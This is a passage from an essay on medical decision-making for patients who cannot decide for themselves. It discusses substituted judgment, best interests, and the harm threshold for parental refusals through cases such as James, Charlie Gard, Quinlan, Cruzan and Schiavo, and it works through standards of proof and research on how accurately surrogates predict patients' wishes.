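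Phillips and Wendler's reasoning points towards giving the convert more protection. They hold that respecting a person includes respecting his changes of mind, and that following the values a man held at 30 does not respect him at 60. If the convert sincerely wanted to live without blood transfusions, his conversion should count fully even though it is recent. A convert who is able to decide for himself can refuse a transfusion on the day he joins. Brudney can reply that doctors would then be obeying an actual decision, whereas with an unconscious man they can only go by authenticity, which comes in degrees. His position is consistent, but it would let people with settled lives keep more influence over their care than people still working out what they believe.

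Irene had shown over months of chemotherapy how much hardship she would accept for a chance of recovery, so her commitment to that value was strong. But her remark in the car is much weaker evidence of commitment, because as far as anyone knows she never returned to the subject, and she laughed off the offer of a directive. On Brudney's view, Claire and Martin could agree on what she would have said and still have to consider other reasons.

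The published replies were divided. Moore and colleagues found that even commentators who shared Brudney's doubts were reluctant to give up the ideal of living by one's own values, while some others insisted again on finding out what the patient would have wanted and doing it. Sulmasy and Snyder criticised the false accuracy and certainty of that approach. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten observed that even surrogates and clinicians who know a patient's values struggle to turn them into a decision. The editors thought only Lantos fully faced Brudney's claim that some bedside decisions involve uncertainty that cannot be removed. They also wonder whether families and clinicians gain something by working through the question together, even if they never find the right answer. That could be a reason to discuss what Irene would have chosen, but it is not yet a reason to follow that choice.

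If a predicted choice sometimes carries little weight, other values have to guide the decision in those cases. Sim and Wrigley, who write about consent to medical research, object that the authentic life, endorsed life and substituted interests accounts each rest largely on one value. They prefer the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who recognised several duties without ranking them in advance.

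Sim and Wrigley give the example of Arthur Riley, a former doctor with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Researchers want to enrol him in a trial of a drug for his mood and behavioural symptoms. He once raised money for a heart charity but never said anything about taking part in research. Sim and Wrigley think his sister-in-law could reasonably consent because the weak evidence of his wishes, the uncertain benefit to him and the social need for better treatment together give her enough reason, though none would be enough alone. They would almost never allow research that carried more than minimal risk and offered him no comparable benefit. But this approach gives a great deal of power to whoever weighs these reasons, and Riley cannot object if his sister-in-law gives society's needs too much weight.

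### When a surrogate may correct the patient

These accounts differ on what to do when the patient would have made a mistake. The table applies them to three patients: one who habitually misjudged probabilities, one who feared needles and regretted the fear, and the devout Witness.

| Account | Misjudged the odds | Regretted a fear of needles | Devoutly rejected blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal substituted judgment | Repeat the mistake, unless the imagined patient is better informed | Refuse the injections | Refuse blood |
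| Authentic life, from Brudney | Best interests may outweigh the mistaken choice | Best interests may outweigh the fear | Refuse blood, in nearly every case |
| Endorsed life, from Phillips and Wendler | Use the correct odds | Accept the injections | Refuse blood |
| Substituted interests, from Sulmasy and Snyder | Use the doctor's account of the odds | Probably accept the injections | Disputed |
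| *A Mixed Judgment Standard* | Use the surrogate's own reasoning | Accept the injections, unless the surrogate shares the fear | Refuse blood, if the surrogate truly adopts his faith |

Toomey's view is closest to the literal rule, because his surrogate tries to put the patient in the position her own decision would have led to. But a daughter who knew her father was ashamed of his fear might well think it more loving to accept the antibiotics.

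The mixed standard corrects the patient's choices the most. It removes his errors, but also his caution or daring, which may have been as much a part of him as his values. Phillips and Wendler allow correction only of mistakes that kept the patient from the life he valued, so their surrogate has to know both what he refused and how he felt about refusing it. The man who lost his temper showed how he felt by apologising. Most people leave less evidence, and a relative who wants a different outcome may be tempted to assume a regret they never expressed.

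Martin would like to set aside what his mother said in the car. Under the endorsed life view, he could do so if she had later called it foolish, but as far as he knows she never did. He can still argue that she lacked the facts, but he would have to respect her dread of losing herself as one of her values.

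## Best interests and the harm threshold

If Claire and Martin gave up trying to agree on what their mother, Irene, would have chosen, they would fall back on her best interests. People have understood this standard in three ways. "Best" can mean medically best, which in effect leaves the decision to her doctors. It can mean what a reasonable person in her position would want. Or it can mean best for Irene in particular, given what she cared about, which is close to Sulmasy and Snyder's substituted interests. Judges in one English case relied on all three.

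### David James

In May 2012 David James, a musician of about 68, went into hospital with a minor problem. He caught an infection there and needed a ventilator. Over the following months he had a stroke, several bouts of organ failure, and a cardiac arrest that took six minutes of CPR to reverse. By autumn he could not sit up, and routine care could hurt him. But he kissed his wife when she leaned over him, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and seemed to enjoy the videos on his son's phone.

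The hospital asked a court to declare that doctors could withhold three treatments if he needed them: strong drugs to raise his blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and CPR. The clinical team unanimously supported this. His family disagreed because he had pulled through every infection so far. He had also once been determined to beat cancer, and they believed he would be just as determined now.

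The trial judge refused the declaration. Fifteen days later, when James was much worse, the Court of Appeal granted it, and he died on the last day of the year. Because the two courts had reasoned so differently, his widow was allowed to appeal to the UK Supreme Court, which decided the case as *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013).

In the Court of Appeal, Sir Alan Ward thought a treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least easing the life-threatening illness, and he held that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden started from James's wishes, but said that a court unsure of them should assume he would act as a reasonable person would, and she thought a reasonable person would refuse the treatment.

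Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed with both. She held that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". A treatment could therefore benefit James without affecting the underlying disease, and "recovery" meant returning to a life he would think worthwhile. An independent specialist had first advised stopping even the treatment James was already receiving, because he would never work as a musician again. Under Hale's approach, only James's own values could show whether life without his work was worth having.

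She still thought the Court of Appeal had made the right order, because by late December James had little chance of regaining even the limited life he had enjoyed in the autumn. The choice between the three versions mattered on the evidence from early December, when he might still have regained that life.

### Wishes as one factor or as the rule

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, under which the judges were deciding, sets out what a decision-maker must do to determine a patient's best interests, though the Act does not define the term. He must consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and when, and help her take part in the decision as far as she can. He must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her, so far as he can find these out. He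 must also consult, where practicable, anyone she named, her carers, and anyone with legal authority to act for her. If the treatment is life-sustaining, he must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death.

The Law Commission, whose 1995 report the Act closely follows, wanted the test to contain "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'", including the patient's concern for other people. Hale gave the example that it cannot be in a patient's best interests to be fed something he dislikes when equally nutritious food is available.

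So the American rule keeps best interests as a fallback, while the English rule makes the patient's wishes part of her best interests, where other considerations can outweigh them. Hale defended this by pointing out that capable patients do not always get what they want either. The comparison holds for a patient who would have wanted treatment, since neither a capable patient nor a court can order a doctor to give it. It fails for refusals, because doctors must obey a capable patient who refuses. If she is unconscious and left no valid advance refusal, the fact that she would have refused is only one consideration, though often a weighty one.

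For Irene, the more obvious difference would be who decides. She appointed nobody, so in England her doctors would decide after consulting Claire and Martin, and could go to the Court of Protection if the dispute continued. The children's equal rank would not cause a deadlock, but they would have less power.

The evidence would be just as thin. Martin makes the same argument from the chemotherapy that James's family made from his cancer. In James's case, the lawyers could agree only that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless, and his doctors and family disagreed about whether it had.

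### Patients who will never wake

Weighing benefits against burdens is simplest when the patient can feel both. For James, pain was a burden and his family's visits were a benefit. A permanently unconscious patient feels neither benefits nor burdens, so it is unclear what to weigh.

In 1993 the English courts decided the case of Anthony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state with no prospect of regaining awareness. Lord Goff asked whether it was in Bland's best interests for doctors to prolong his life by artificial feeding, rather than whether it was in his best interests to die. Because the feeding did Bland no good, there was no benefit to weigh, and the doctors could lawfully stop. Goff's wording requires doctors to justify continuing treatment rather than stopping it. This settles the legal question, but it doesn't explain how Bland could have had interests at all.

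Andersson and Johansson, in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, discuss two philosophers' views of what can be good for an unconscious patient. Ronald Dworkin distinguished a person's experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from her critical interests, in having a life that is good as a whole. On his view, treatment can make an unconscious patient's life go better or worse, much as the last scene of a play affects the whole play. Jennifer Hawkins argued that nothing can be good for a person unless she experiences it at some point and responds well to it. Andersson and Johansson find Hawkins's account less puzzling, but they apply it only to patients who will wake up. They accept that perhaps nothing can be good for someone who will never be conscious again.

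If Hawkins is right, best interests gives no guidance about a patient like Bland, and the decision has to rest on something else, such as his earlier wishes, his family's needs or the cost of his care. If Dworkin is right, the standard applies, but a surrogate needs to know what kind of life the patient wanted. Substituted judgment requires the same evidence, and surrogates turn to best interests when they don't have it.

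Irene's position differs from Bland's because her doctors expect her to survive with some awareness. Her children can reasonably consider whether the tube in her neck would distress her and whether she would enjoy their visits.

### Parents and the state

A baby has no past values to consult, so the version of best interests that Hale preferred gives little guidance. Parents usually decide instead. The question is how bad a parent's decision must be before a court may overrule it.

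In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), the American paediatrician Diekema argued that best interests is the wrong test for deciding when the state should override parents. He wrote that the test is hard to apply outside emergencies, because people can reasonably disagree about, say, a cleft lip repair. It also leaves open whose values should count, since Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood for their child may sincerely believe they are saving the child from something worse than death. Diekema added that doctors tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones and to underestimate how much children suffer during chemotherapy. He also objected that nobody expects parents to do the best for each child in everything else. They may decline to pay for university, or drive a child through traffic to get their own coffee.

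In place of best interests he proposed a harm threshold. The state should step in only if the parents' decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm, compared with the other options, and the harm is preventable. He added conditions on when the state may force treatment:

- the harm is imminent, and the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it;
- the treatment has proven efficacy;
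- the treatment does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits over burdens is significantly better than that of the parents' choice;
- no less intrusive option that the parents would find more acceptable would prevent the harm;
- the state would do the same in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons;
- most parents would agree that it was reasonable.

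Giving a bleeding child a blood transfusion against the parents' wishes easily meets the harm threshold. Routine vaccination against their wishes usually does not, because an unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town is seldom in imminent danger. A tetanus injection for a child with a deep, dirty wound may be an exception.

Colin Newmark's case was harder. He was a young boy in Delaware with an aggressive lymphoma, and his parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40% chance of survival. Refusing raised his risk of death from about 60% to 100%, which is plainly serious harm. The state's Supreme Court nevertheless sided with the parents, because the treatment was so toxic and so likely to fail. Diekema thinks the judges had the right concern, even if one might disagree with their calculation. But the court decided the case by comparing benefits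 and burdens, which is also mainly how best interests judgments are made. In a case like Colin's, the harm threshold mostly changes how much the benefits of treatment must outweigh its burdens before a court intervenes.

Lainie Ross defends parental discretion more directly. Her "constrained parental autonomy," as Diekema describes it, would let parents trade one child's best interests for the good of the family, provided they meet every child's basic needs. A family could then turn down a distant specialist for one child because moving would uproot the others, as long as the local treatment was adequate.

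Defenders of the best interests standard reply that critics take the word "best" too literally. Loretta Kopelman wrote that the standard asks decision-makers to focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives, and does not require whatever is ideal for the child regardless of everyone else. Diekema answers that this is no longer a best interests standard. The disagreement is partly about the name, which can matter in court because a judge told to find the best option may overrule parents who chose the second best.

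### Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard was born in August 2016 and seemed healthy. By October he was in Great Ormond Street Hospital in London with a rare inherited disease that deprives cells of energy. It damaged his brain and muscles, and he came to depend on a ventilator. His parents learned of an experimental treatment, nucleoside therapy, that had helped some patients with a milder related disease. His doctors were preparing to try it when, in January 2017, he began to have prolonged seizures. They concluded that the therapy would now be futile and asked the High Court to let them withdraw the ventilator. An American neurologist was still willing to give the therapy, although he called it unlikely to work and had never examined Charlie.

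The European Court of Human Rights' *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017) describes how the English courts handled Charlie Gard's case. The High Court judge began from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life and tried to take Charlie's assumed point of view. He found that the therapy, which nobody had tried even on mice with Charlie's mutation, would bring no effective benefit. Charlie could probably feel pain but could not react to it meaningfully. The judge ruled that it was in Charlie's best interests to be allowed to die.

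On appeal, the parents' lawyers argued that this was the wrong test. They said that because Charlie's parents had a real alternative to offer, a court should block it only if it was likely to cause him "significant harm", the test English law uses for taking a child into care. They relied on the 2014 case of Ashya King, whose parents had preferred a different form of radiotherapy. The judges rejected the argument because Charlie's therapy was not a viable option. King's two treatments had been about equally good, so the court could leave the choice to his parents. Bridgeman, a law professor, calls the legal basis for the parents' argument tenuous, because case law firmly establishes the judge's duty to determine the child's best interests.

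The Court of Appeal added that the parents would have lost even under the test they proposed. The therapy, a powder added to Charlie's feed, might have been fairly harmless, but he would have needed months of ventilation to receive it. The court counted those months as harmful partly because the trial judge had already found that continued ventilation was not in Charlie's best interests, so its finding of harm was not an independent check on the judge's ruling.

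The two tests could have given different answers if Charlie had been unable to feel anything. Ventilation would then have caused him no pain, and under a harm threshold his parents would have had a good case for taking him to America. Under best interests, a court could still have stopped them because the treatment offered him no benefit. *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making* (Wilkinson, 2019) lists prolonged life support for a child without consciousness under several headings, from uncertain benefit to certain and significant harm, because reasonable people evaluate it so differently.

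Wilkinson thinks this kind of moral uncertainty is a reason to let parents decide. He would have courts apply a harm test only when asked to stop parents from pursuing treatment that other professionals are offering. The test would cover Charlie's parents, but not parents who demand treatment that no doctor will give. His proposal gives weight to a second medical opinion without making every doctor do what parents want. Its weakness is that families with money or a large public following are more likely to find a willing doctor.

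*Is 'best interests' the right standard in cases like that of Charlie Gard?* (2019) contrasts the English approach with that of the United States, where clinicians and courts tend to defer to parents unless their choices expose the child to avoidable harm. Keown (2025) raises a different objection, that the law recognises the equal dignity of disabled and non-disabled infants, and that this is inconsistent with holding that a disability can deprive an infant's life of benefit. Charlie's parents objected more narrowly. They accepted that the life he then had was not worth sustaining without hope of improvement, but disputed how much hope there was.

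In 2018, the parents of another seriously ill child, Alfie Evans, argued for a harm test. The UK Supreme Court's *Permission to appeal determination* records their complaint that the existing law was illogical. The court again declined to change the law.

### Predicting what a child will later want

Older children have views of their own, and these may change. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) starts with the case of Hannah, a 12-year-old whose cancer treatment has damaged her heart. She refuses a transplant, understands that she will probably die within months, and says she will not change her mind. Hannah Jones, the real girl on whom the case is based, changed her mind, had the transplant, and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

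A proposed algorithm, which nobody has built, would predict such changes by estimating what a child will want once she is older. It would be a version of the algorithms researchers have designed to estimate what an unconscious adult would choose. The tool would combine data on many other young people with whatever is known about the child. Unlike an unconscious adult, the child could also answer questions about how she weighs risks and benefits.

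Wilkinson and colleagues think it would be most useful for young people who lack full capacity now but will probably gain it. They point out that adults are usually thought to have a right to be wrong, so if a young person already has capacity, a prediction of regret would not justify overruling her, though her doctors could tell her about it. A child who will never gain capacity has no later, capable self whose wishes could be predicted.

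Even for the middle group, they deny that the predicted preference works like substituted judgment. An adult who loses capacity was once entitled to decide for herself, and her earlier wishes keep some of that authority. The 18-year-old Hannah does not exist when the doctors must decide, and may never exist if they respect the refusal, so she cannot have authority over a decision that determines whether she will exist. Her predicted view can still count as evidence of what is good for the 12-year-old, but it would not be decisive, because an adult can be wrong about her own interests. She may, for example, still believe that vaccines are harmful.

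The decision may also change the patient's preference. A teenager who starts a treatment may build her identity around it and later endorse it, even though she would have endorsed going without it just as firmly. Other choices lead to regret whichever option is taken. Hannah may have accepted the transplant partly because nobody forced it on her, so a correct prediction that she would accept it might have become false if her doctors had used it to overrule her.

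Testing the tool would take years, because researchers would have to record what children say and wait for them to grow up. It is also unclear how accurate the tool would need to be. A predictor for adults is worth considering if it is more accurate than their relatives, but parents and doctors deciding for a child are not trying to predict her later wishes, so there is no comparable accuracy to measure the tool against. Nor is it obvious which age the tool should predict her wishes for, since a person may judge the same operation differently at 18, at 40 and near the end of her life. And if Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have learned whether she would have stood by her refusal. Researchers who follow up children like her can ask only the survivors, and most of those who refuse a life-saving operation will have died.

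## How courts establish what a patient wanted: Quinlan, Cruzan and Schiavo

If Claire and Martin cannot agree about their mother, Irene, a judge may have to decide what her remark in the car proves. American judges have faced such questions since the 1970s, most famously in three cases about young women who had permanently lost consciousness. In each case, the courts had to decide what counts as evidence of a patient's wishes and how strong that evidence must be before doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment.

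### Karen Ann Quinlan

On the night of 15 April 1975 Karen Quinlan, then 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of 15 minutes, and nobody established why. This left her in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient wakes and sleeps but is not aware of herself or anyone else. She breathed with a respirator, and the medical witnesses expected her to die soon without it.

Karen Quinlan's father, Joseph, asked a court to make him her guardian, with the power to have her respirator withdrawn. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state of New Jersey and the lawyer appointed to represent her all opposed him. Witnesses recalled that in several conversations about people who were terminally ill, she had said firmly that she would not want to be kept alive that way. The trial judge gave these remarks little weight and refused the request. He also put a stranger in charge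 of her medical care, because he thought anguish would distort her father's decisions.

In March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously sided with the father. In *In Re Quinlan*, Chief Justice Hughes (1976) agreed with the trial judge that the remarks were "remote and impersonal", and said the court could not tell from them what she would choose. But he had no doubt that if she could wake for a moment, knowing she would soon relapse, she would be entitled to refuse the respirator. He thought she should not lose that right only because she could not exercise it, so he let her guardian and family give their best judgment of whether she would refuse. Society should accept their answer, he wrote, because the overwhelming majority of its members would choose the same for themselves or those closest to them.

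The ruling therefore rested on a father's knowledge of his daughter and a guess about people in general, and the court tested neither. As a safeguard, the court required her doctors and a hospital ethics committee to agree that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness, but it did not require anyone to check whether the family was right about her wishes. Under those conditions, withdrawing the respirator would not be a crime, and families in similar cases would generally not need to go to court.

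Her doctors took her off the respirator that May, and she went on breathing without it. She lived in a nursing home, still unconscious, until June 1985.

### When there are no past wishes

Quinlan had at least said something, but Joseph Saikewicz, the Massachusetts man with leukaemia, had never been able to speak. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court thought that what most people would prefer could be fair evidence of what Quinlan would have wanted, because anyone with her injury would be as unaware as she was. For Saikewicz, the comparable question would have been whether people would accept something painful and unfamiliar for reasons they could not understand.

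The trial judge had listed six considerations against treatment: Saikewicz's age, the side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering, his inability to cooperate, and the quality of life he could expect afterwards. The higher court accepted the first four as factors anyone would weigh, and treated his inability to cooperate as specific to him. It refused to read the quality of life consideration as a claim that a disabled man's life was worth less. The judges called their decision substituted judgment, but it is hard to tell apart from a best interests decision.

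New York's highest court reached the opposite result in a comparable case, *In re Storar*. It would not let doctors stop blood transfusions for a severely disabled man with terminal cancer, because he had never been competent and so had made no choice for the court to find. New York's rule therefore let nobody refuse life-sustaining treatment for such a patient, while a Massachusetts judge could always reach an answer, though most of it would come from the judge rather than the patient.

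Massachusetts also kept these decisions for judges, where New Jersey had left them to families and doctors. Many doctors resented this. *Medical Decisionmaking for Incompetent Persons* (1987), a law review article, cites a comment in the *New England Journal of Medicine* headed "Judges as Physicians". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held to its position in *In the Matter of Spring* (1980), a case about an elderly man on dialysis. He had never said what he would want, but his wife and son believed he would ask to stop. The family's opinion counted as evidence, but the decision still belonged to the court.

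### A graded test

In 1985 New Jersey's judges considered an 84-year-old nursing-home resident, Conroy, who had severe and irreversible mental and physical illnesses and was fed through a tube in her nose. They devised three tests, any one of which would allow a surrogate to stop treatment:

- **Subjective:** there is clear evidence that the patient would have refused.
- **Limited-objective:** there is some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, and the pain and suffering of a longer life markedly outweigh its satisfactions.
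- **Pure-objective:** there is no trustworthy evidence of her wishes, but she suffers so much that continuing treatment would be inhumane.

If she meets none of them, treatment continues. The less a court knows about the patient's wishes, the worse her suffering has to be.

The scale usefully lets weak evidence count without treating it as strong. Irene's "Don't let me end up like that" would probably qualify as some trustworthy evidence. Claire would then also have to show that life with one side paralysed and little speech would bring her mother far more suffering than satisfaction. No one can show that on the sixth day, so the ventilator would stay on. The tests might not apply to Irene, though, because the New Jersey court later limited them to elderly patients with shortened life expectancies, and she could live for years.

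The tests work badly for permanently unconscious patients, who feel no pain and so can never meet either of the objective tests. Without clear evidence of her wishes, such a patient would stay on treatment indefinitely. The court faced this problem in 1987 in the case of a 31-year-old woman named Jobes. It found the evidence of her past remarks insufficient, then returned to the approach in *Quinlan* and let her family decide.

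New York allowed no such scale. In 1988 its highest court ruled on a 77-year-old woman, Mrs O'Connor, whose strokes had left her conscious and able to answer simple questions. She had said several times that she did not want life support if she could no longer care for herself. But both her daughters testified that they did not know whether she would refuse tube feeding in her present condition. The court ordered the feeding tube over her family's objection because it required proof of "a firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in circumstances like hers. O'Connor's situation was similar to Irene's, and there was better evidence of what she wanted.

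### Nancy Cruzan

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when her car overturned in Missouri on 11 January 1983. Paramedics restarted her heart, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She could breathe unaided but was in a persistent vegetative state, and surgeons placed a feeding tube in her stomach. Once it was clear that she would not recover, her parents asked the staff of the state hospital to stop the feeding. The staff refused without a court's approval.

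The main evidence came from a former housemate, Athena Comer, whose sister had fallen ill suddenly and died in the night. Doctors had told the Comers that the sister would have been in a vegetative state if she had survived. Comer and Cruzan discussed this for about half an hour, roughly a year before the crash. Comer testified that Cruzan said several times she would not want to live like that. Cruzan's sister described two other serious conversations, one after a stillbirth in the family and one after their grandmother's death.

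The trial judge authorised the parents to stop the feeding, but in 1988 Missouri's Supreme Court reversed him by a divided vote. It required clear and convincing evidence of Cruzan's wishes, and found her conversation with Comer "unreliable" because it was an informal reaction to other people's illnesses.

The case then went to the US Supreme Court, which upheld Missouri's decision by five votes to four on 25 June 1990. Chief Justice Rehnquist assumed for the sake of the case that the Constitution gives a capable person the right to refuse life-saving food and water. He reasoned that an unconscious person cannot use that right herself, so a state may demand strong proof that her surrogate is doing what she wanted. Missouri also did not have to defer to Cruzan's parents. Rehnquist accepted that they were loving, but thought that close relatives may not want to watch a life they see as hopeless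 go on, and that their view may not match the patient's.

That autumn the family found friends of Cruzan who had not testified before, and her parents went back to the trial judge, Charles Teel. *Nancy Cruzan's sister discusses long court battle* (Nieland, 1994) reports that the new witnesses said Cruzan had talked to them about the Quinlan case. They also recalled her saying that she would not want to live like a disabled girl whom carers kept alive by force-feeding. The state had withdrawn from the case by then, so its lawyers did not challenge the witnesses. Cruzan's doctor, who had wanted the feeding to continue, changed his mind. Asked to imagine himself in her state, he said "it would be a living hell" (*Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). His answer was much weaker evidence of her wishes than of his own.

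On 14 December Teel found clear and convincing evidence that Cruzan would want the feeding to end. She died on 26 December.

### Which mistake is worse

"Clear and convincing" is one of three standards of proof in American courts. According to the Louisiana State University Law Center, it is stricter than the standard for most civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, or about 51% likely. It is less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges define it in words rather than percentages. In New Jersey, the evidence must leave the judge with a firm belief, without hesitancy, that the facts are true.

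A court that rules on life-sustaining treatment can err by stopping treatment the patient wanted or by continuing treatment she did not want. Raising the standard of proof for stopping treatment makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. How high the standard should be therefore depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse treatment, *S* the harm of wrongly stopping and *C* the harm of wrongly continuing. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *S* for stopping and *p* × *C* for continuing, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *C*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard of proof. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad as wrongly continuing, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

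In a 1988 Colorado poll, 85% of people said they would not want artificial feeding if they became permanently unconscious. Suppose, then, that among 100 permanently unconscious patients, 85 would refuse it and 15 would want it. Suppose also that one in five of each group left clear evidence of their wishes, and that such evidence is never misleading. The one-in-five figure is invented, but it is in line with 1980s surveys in which between 9% and 23% of Americans had put treatment instructions in writing.

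| Rule | Patients taken off treatment | Stopped, though they wanted it | Continued, though they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless there is clear proof that the patient would refuse | 17 | 0 | 68 |
| Stop unless there is clear proof that the patient would want treatment | 97 | 12 | 0 |

The first rule, which is roughly Missouri's, wrongly continues treatment 68 times. The second wrongly stops it 12 times, each time causing the death of someone who wanted to live. The rules do equal harm if wrongly stopping is 68/12, or about 5.7, times as bad as wrongly continuing. A judge who thinks it is worse than that should prefer Missouri's rule, and otherwise the second. Letting families decide would produce some of each error, in proportions that depend on how often families are right.

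Rehnquist thought wrongly stopping treatment was far worse than wrongly continuing it, because nobody can undo it. If treatment continues, new evidence may turn up, medicine may advance, or the law may change. Justice Brennan, in dissent, answered that neither error can be undone from the patient's point of view. Keeping her alive against her will, he argued, prolongs a state she would have found degrading and distorts the memory she leaves behind, and stopping later does not reverse that harm.

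Brennan also called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". He was wrong in Cruzan's case, because new witnesses came forward within six months. But if those witnesses were right, doctors had been feeding her against her wishes for years, which was the harm he had in mind.

Two of Brennan's other arguments are harder to answer. He argued that Missouri's rule could not be an even-handed attempt to find out what Cruzan would choose, because it demanded strong proof that she would refuse feeding and no proof that she would want it. He also feared that a high standard would lead to deaths, because families and doctors may hesitate to start a treatment they know will be very hard to stop, even when it offers some chance of recovery. Irene's emergency doctors put her on a ventilator without knowing her wishes partly because they could withdraw it later, which they could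 not count on under a strict enough rule.

The calculation also uses a poll as evidence about a particular woman, which judges have been reluctant to do. Hughes did rely on what most people would choose. But the Massachusetts judges considered this important, though never decisive, for a patient like Quinlan, and a Florida appeal court was even more wary of it.

### Terri Schiavo

Terri Schiavo was 26 when her heart stopped on 25 February 1990, for reasons that remain unknown. She never regained consciousness. By 1996, scans showed fluid where much of her cerebral cortex had been, but she could live for many years with a feeding tube. In May 1998 her husband and guardian, Michael, asked a Florida court to authorise the tube's removal. Her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, opposed him and prayed for her recovery.

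Terri Schiavo had left nothing in writing. Her husband testified that when she was about 20 she had said she would not want to be a burden to anyone, and the court heard of a few other remarks to friends and family. Before the trial, a guardian ad litem appointed by the court to represent her interests reported that the husband's testimony was not clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, according to Quimbee's *In re The Guardianship of Theresa Marie Schiavo*. Each side was suspicious of the other because a malpractice award had created a large fund for her care, which her husband would inherit if she died and which would presumably go to her parents if he divorced her first. The appeal judges saw no evidence that either side was acting for financial gain.

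Florida, like Missouri, required clear and convincing evidence of what the patient wanted. In an earlier case, *In Re Guardianship of Browning*, Florida's appeal judges had ruled on the care of Estelle Browning, an incapacitated woman who had signed a written declaration. They held that a surrogate must make the decision that such evidence shows the patient would make, and must choose life if in reasonable doubt. After a trial in January 2000, Judge George Greer found that the evidence met this standard and ordered the tube's removal.

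Altenbernd (2001), in *Guardianship of Schiavo*, upheld the order for the appeal court. He conceded that Schiavo's statements were "few and they were oral", but thought that together with the other evidence about her they gave Greer enough to decide. He held that a judge can be clearly convinced even when witnesses contradict each other. He also specified the circumstances of the choice, which the rule of substituted judgment usually leaves vague, by asking what she would choose after ten years without awareness rather than after a few weeks in a coma.

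One witness had described surveys in which most people did not want treatment to go on indefinitely without a reasonable prospect of cure. Altenbernd doubted this was relevant, because a judge who relied on surveys might end up deciding what was best for Schiavo while believing he was finding out what she wanted.

The evidence that Florida's judges accepted was, on its face, thinner than the evidence that Missouri's Supreme Court had rejected in Cruzan's case. Cruzan had spoken at length about the condition she was later in. The law professor O. Carter Snead argues that Florida's courts in effect abandoned the clear and convincing standard, but a federal appeal court concluded in 2005 that they had applied it. The standard's wording allows both views because it does not define how specific or how numerous a patient's remarks must be. Much therefore depends on the trial judge, who hears the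 witnesses and decides whom to believe. On appeal, Florida's judges considered only whether Greer had enough evidence for his conclusion.

The Schindlers kept returning to court, and in 2003 Florida's Second District Court of Appeal reviewed the dispute for the fourth time and again upheld the order. Doctors removed the tube that October, and within a week Florida's legislature passed a law that let Governor Jeb Bush order it reinserted. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down in 2004. Greer set 18 March 2005 for the next removal. Three days after that date, President George W. Bush signed an act of Congress that allowed the parents to take their case to a federal court, but the federal judges declined to order that feeding resume. Schiavo died on 31 March. The two laws changed who could decide but added no evidence of what she had wanted.

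### What the law requires now

*Cruzan* is still the leading Supreme Court ruling on the subject (PolicyRisk, *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health*, 2026). The Constitution permits states to demand clear and convincing evidence of what a patient wanted but does not require them to (Lewis, *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*, 2022), so the rule varies from state to state.

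Nearly every state appeals court that has considered the issue has followed *Quinlan* in allowing doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment for a patient who cannot decide, according to the reference article *Quinlan, in Re*. In most cases, relatives and doctors now make the decision without a judge, as the uniform act allows. In 2010, New York's legislature replaced the strict rule from O'Connor's case with a law that allows relatives to decide under certain conditions.

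In Massachusetts, judges still make some treatment decisions for patients without capacity, such as whether to give antipsychotic drugs. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), the Committee for Public Counsel Services' guide for lawyers who represent these patients, says the judge must hold a full hearing, with the patient present and represented by a lawyer, and may not simply approve what the patient's doctors think best.

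Standards of proof matter most when a family disagrees. If Claire and Martin agreed, they could probably have their mother's ventilator stopped or continued without anyone testing their evidence. Since they disagree, a judge may have to weigh one remark in a car against several months of chemotherapy. Under the ordinary civil standard, Claire would win if the judge thought it slightly more likely than not that Irene would refuse the ventilator. If the standard were clear and convincing evidence, Claire would almost certainly lose, even if the judge thought she was probably right.

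## How accurately surrogates predict patients' choices

In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court let Joseph Quinlan say what his daughter would have wanted, on the assumption that her family would know. Researchers have since tested that assumption by asking people who can still speak for themselves which treatments they would want if they fell gravely ill, and asking their likely surrogates to predict the answers. The share of predictions that match, called surrogate accuracy, averages about two-thirds, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often a stranger would be right.

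### Pairs and imagined illnesses

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point out that nobody can find out what a patient wants while she is unconscious, which is what researchers would ideally compare with her surrogate's decision.

Researchers test surrogates with hypothetical scenarios. In a typical one, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The patient says whether she would want the staff to try to restart her heart if it stopped. The surrogate, who has not heard her answer, then predicts it.

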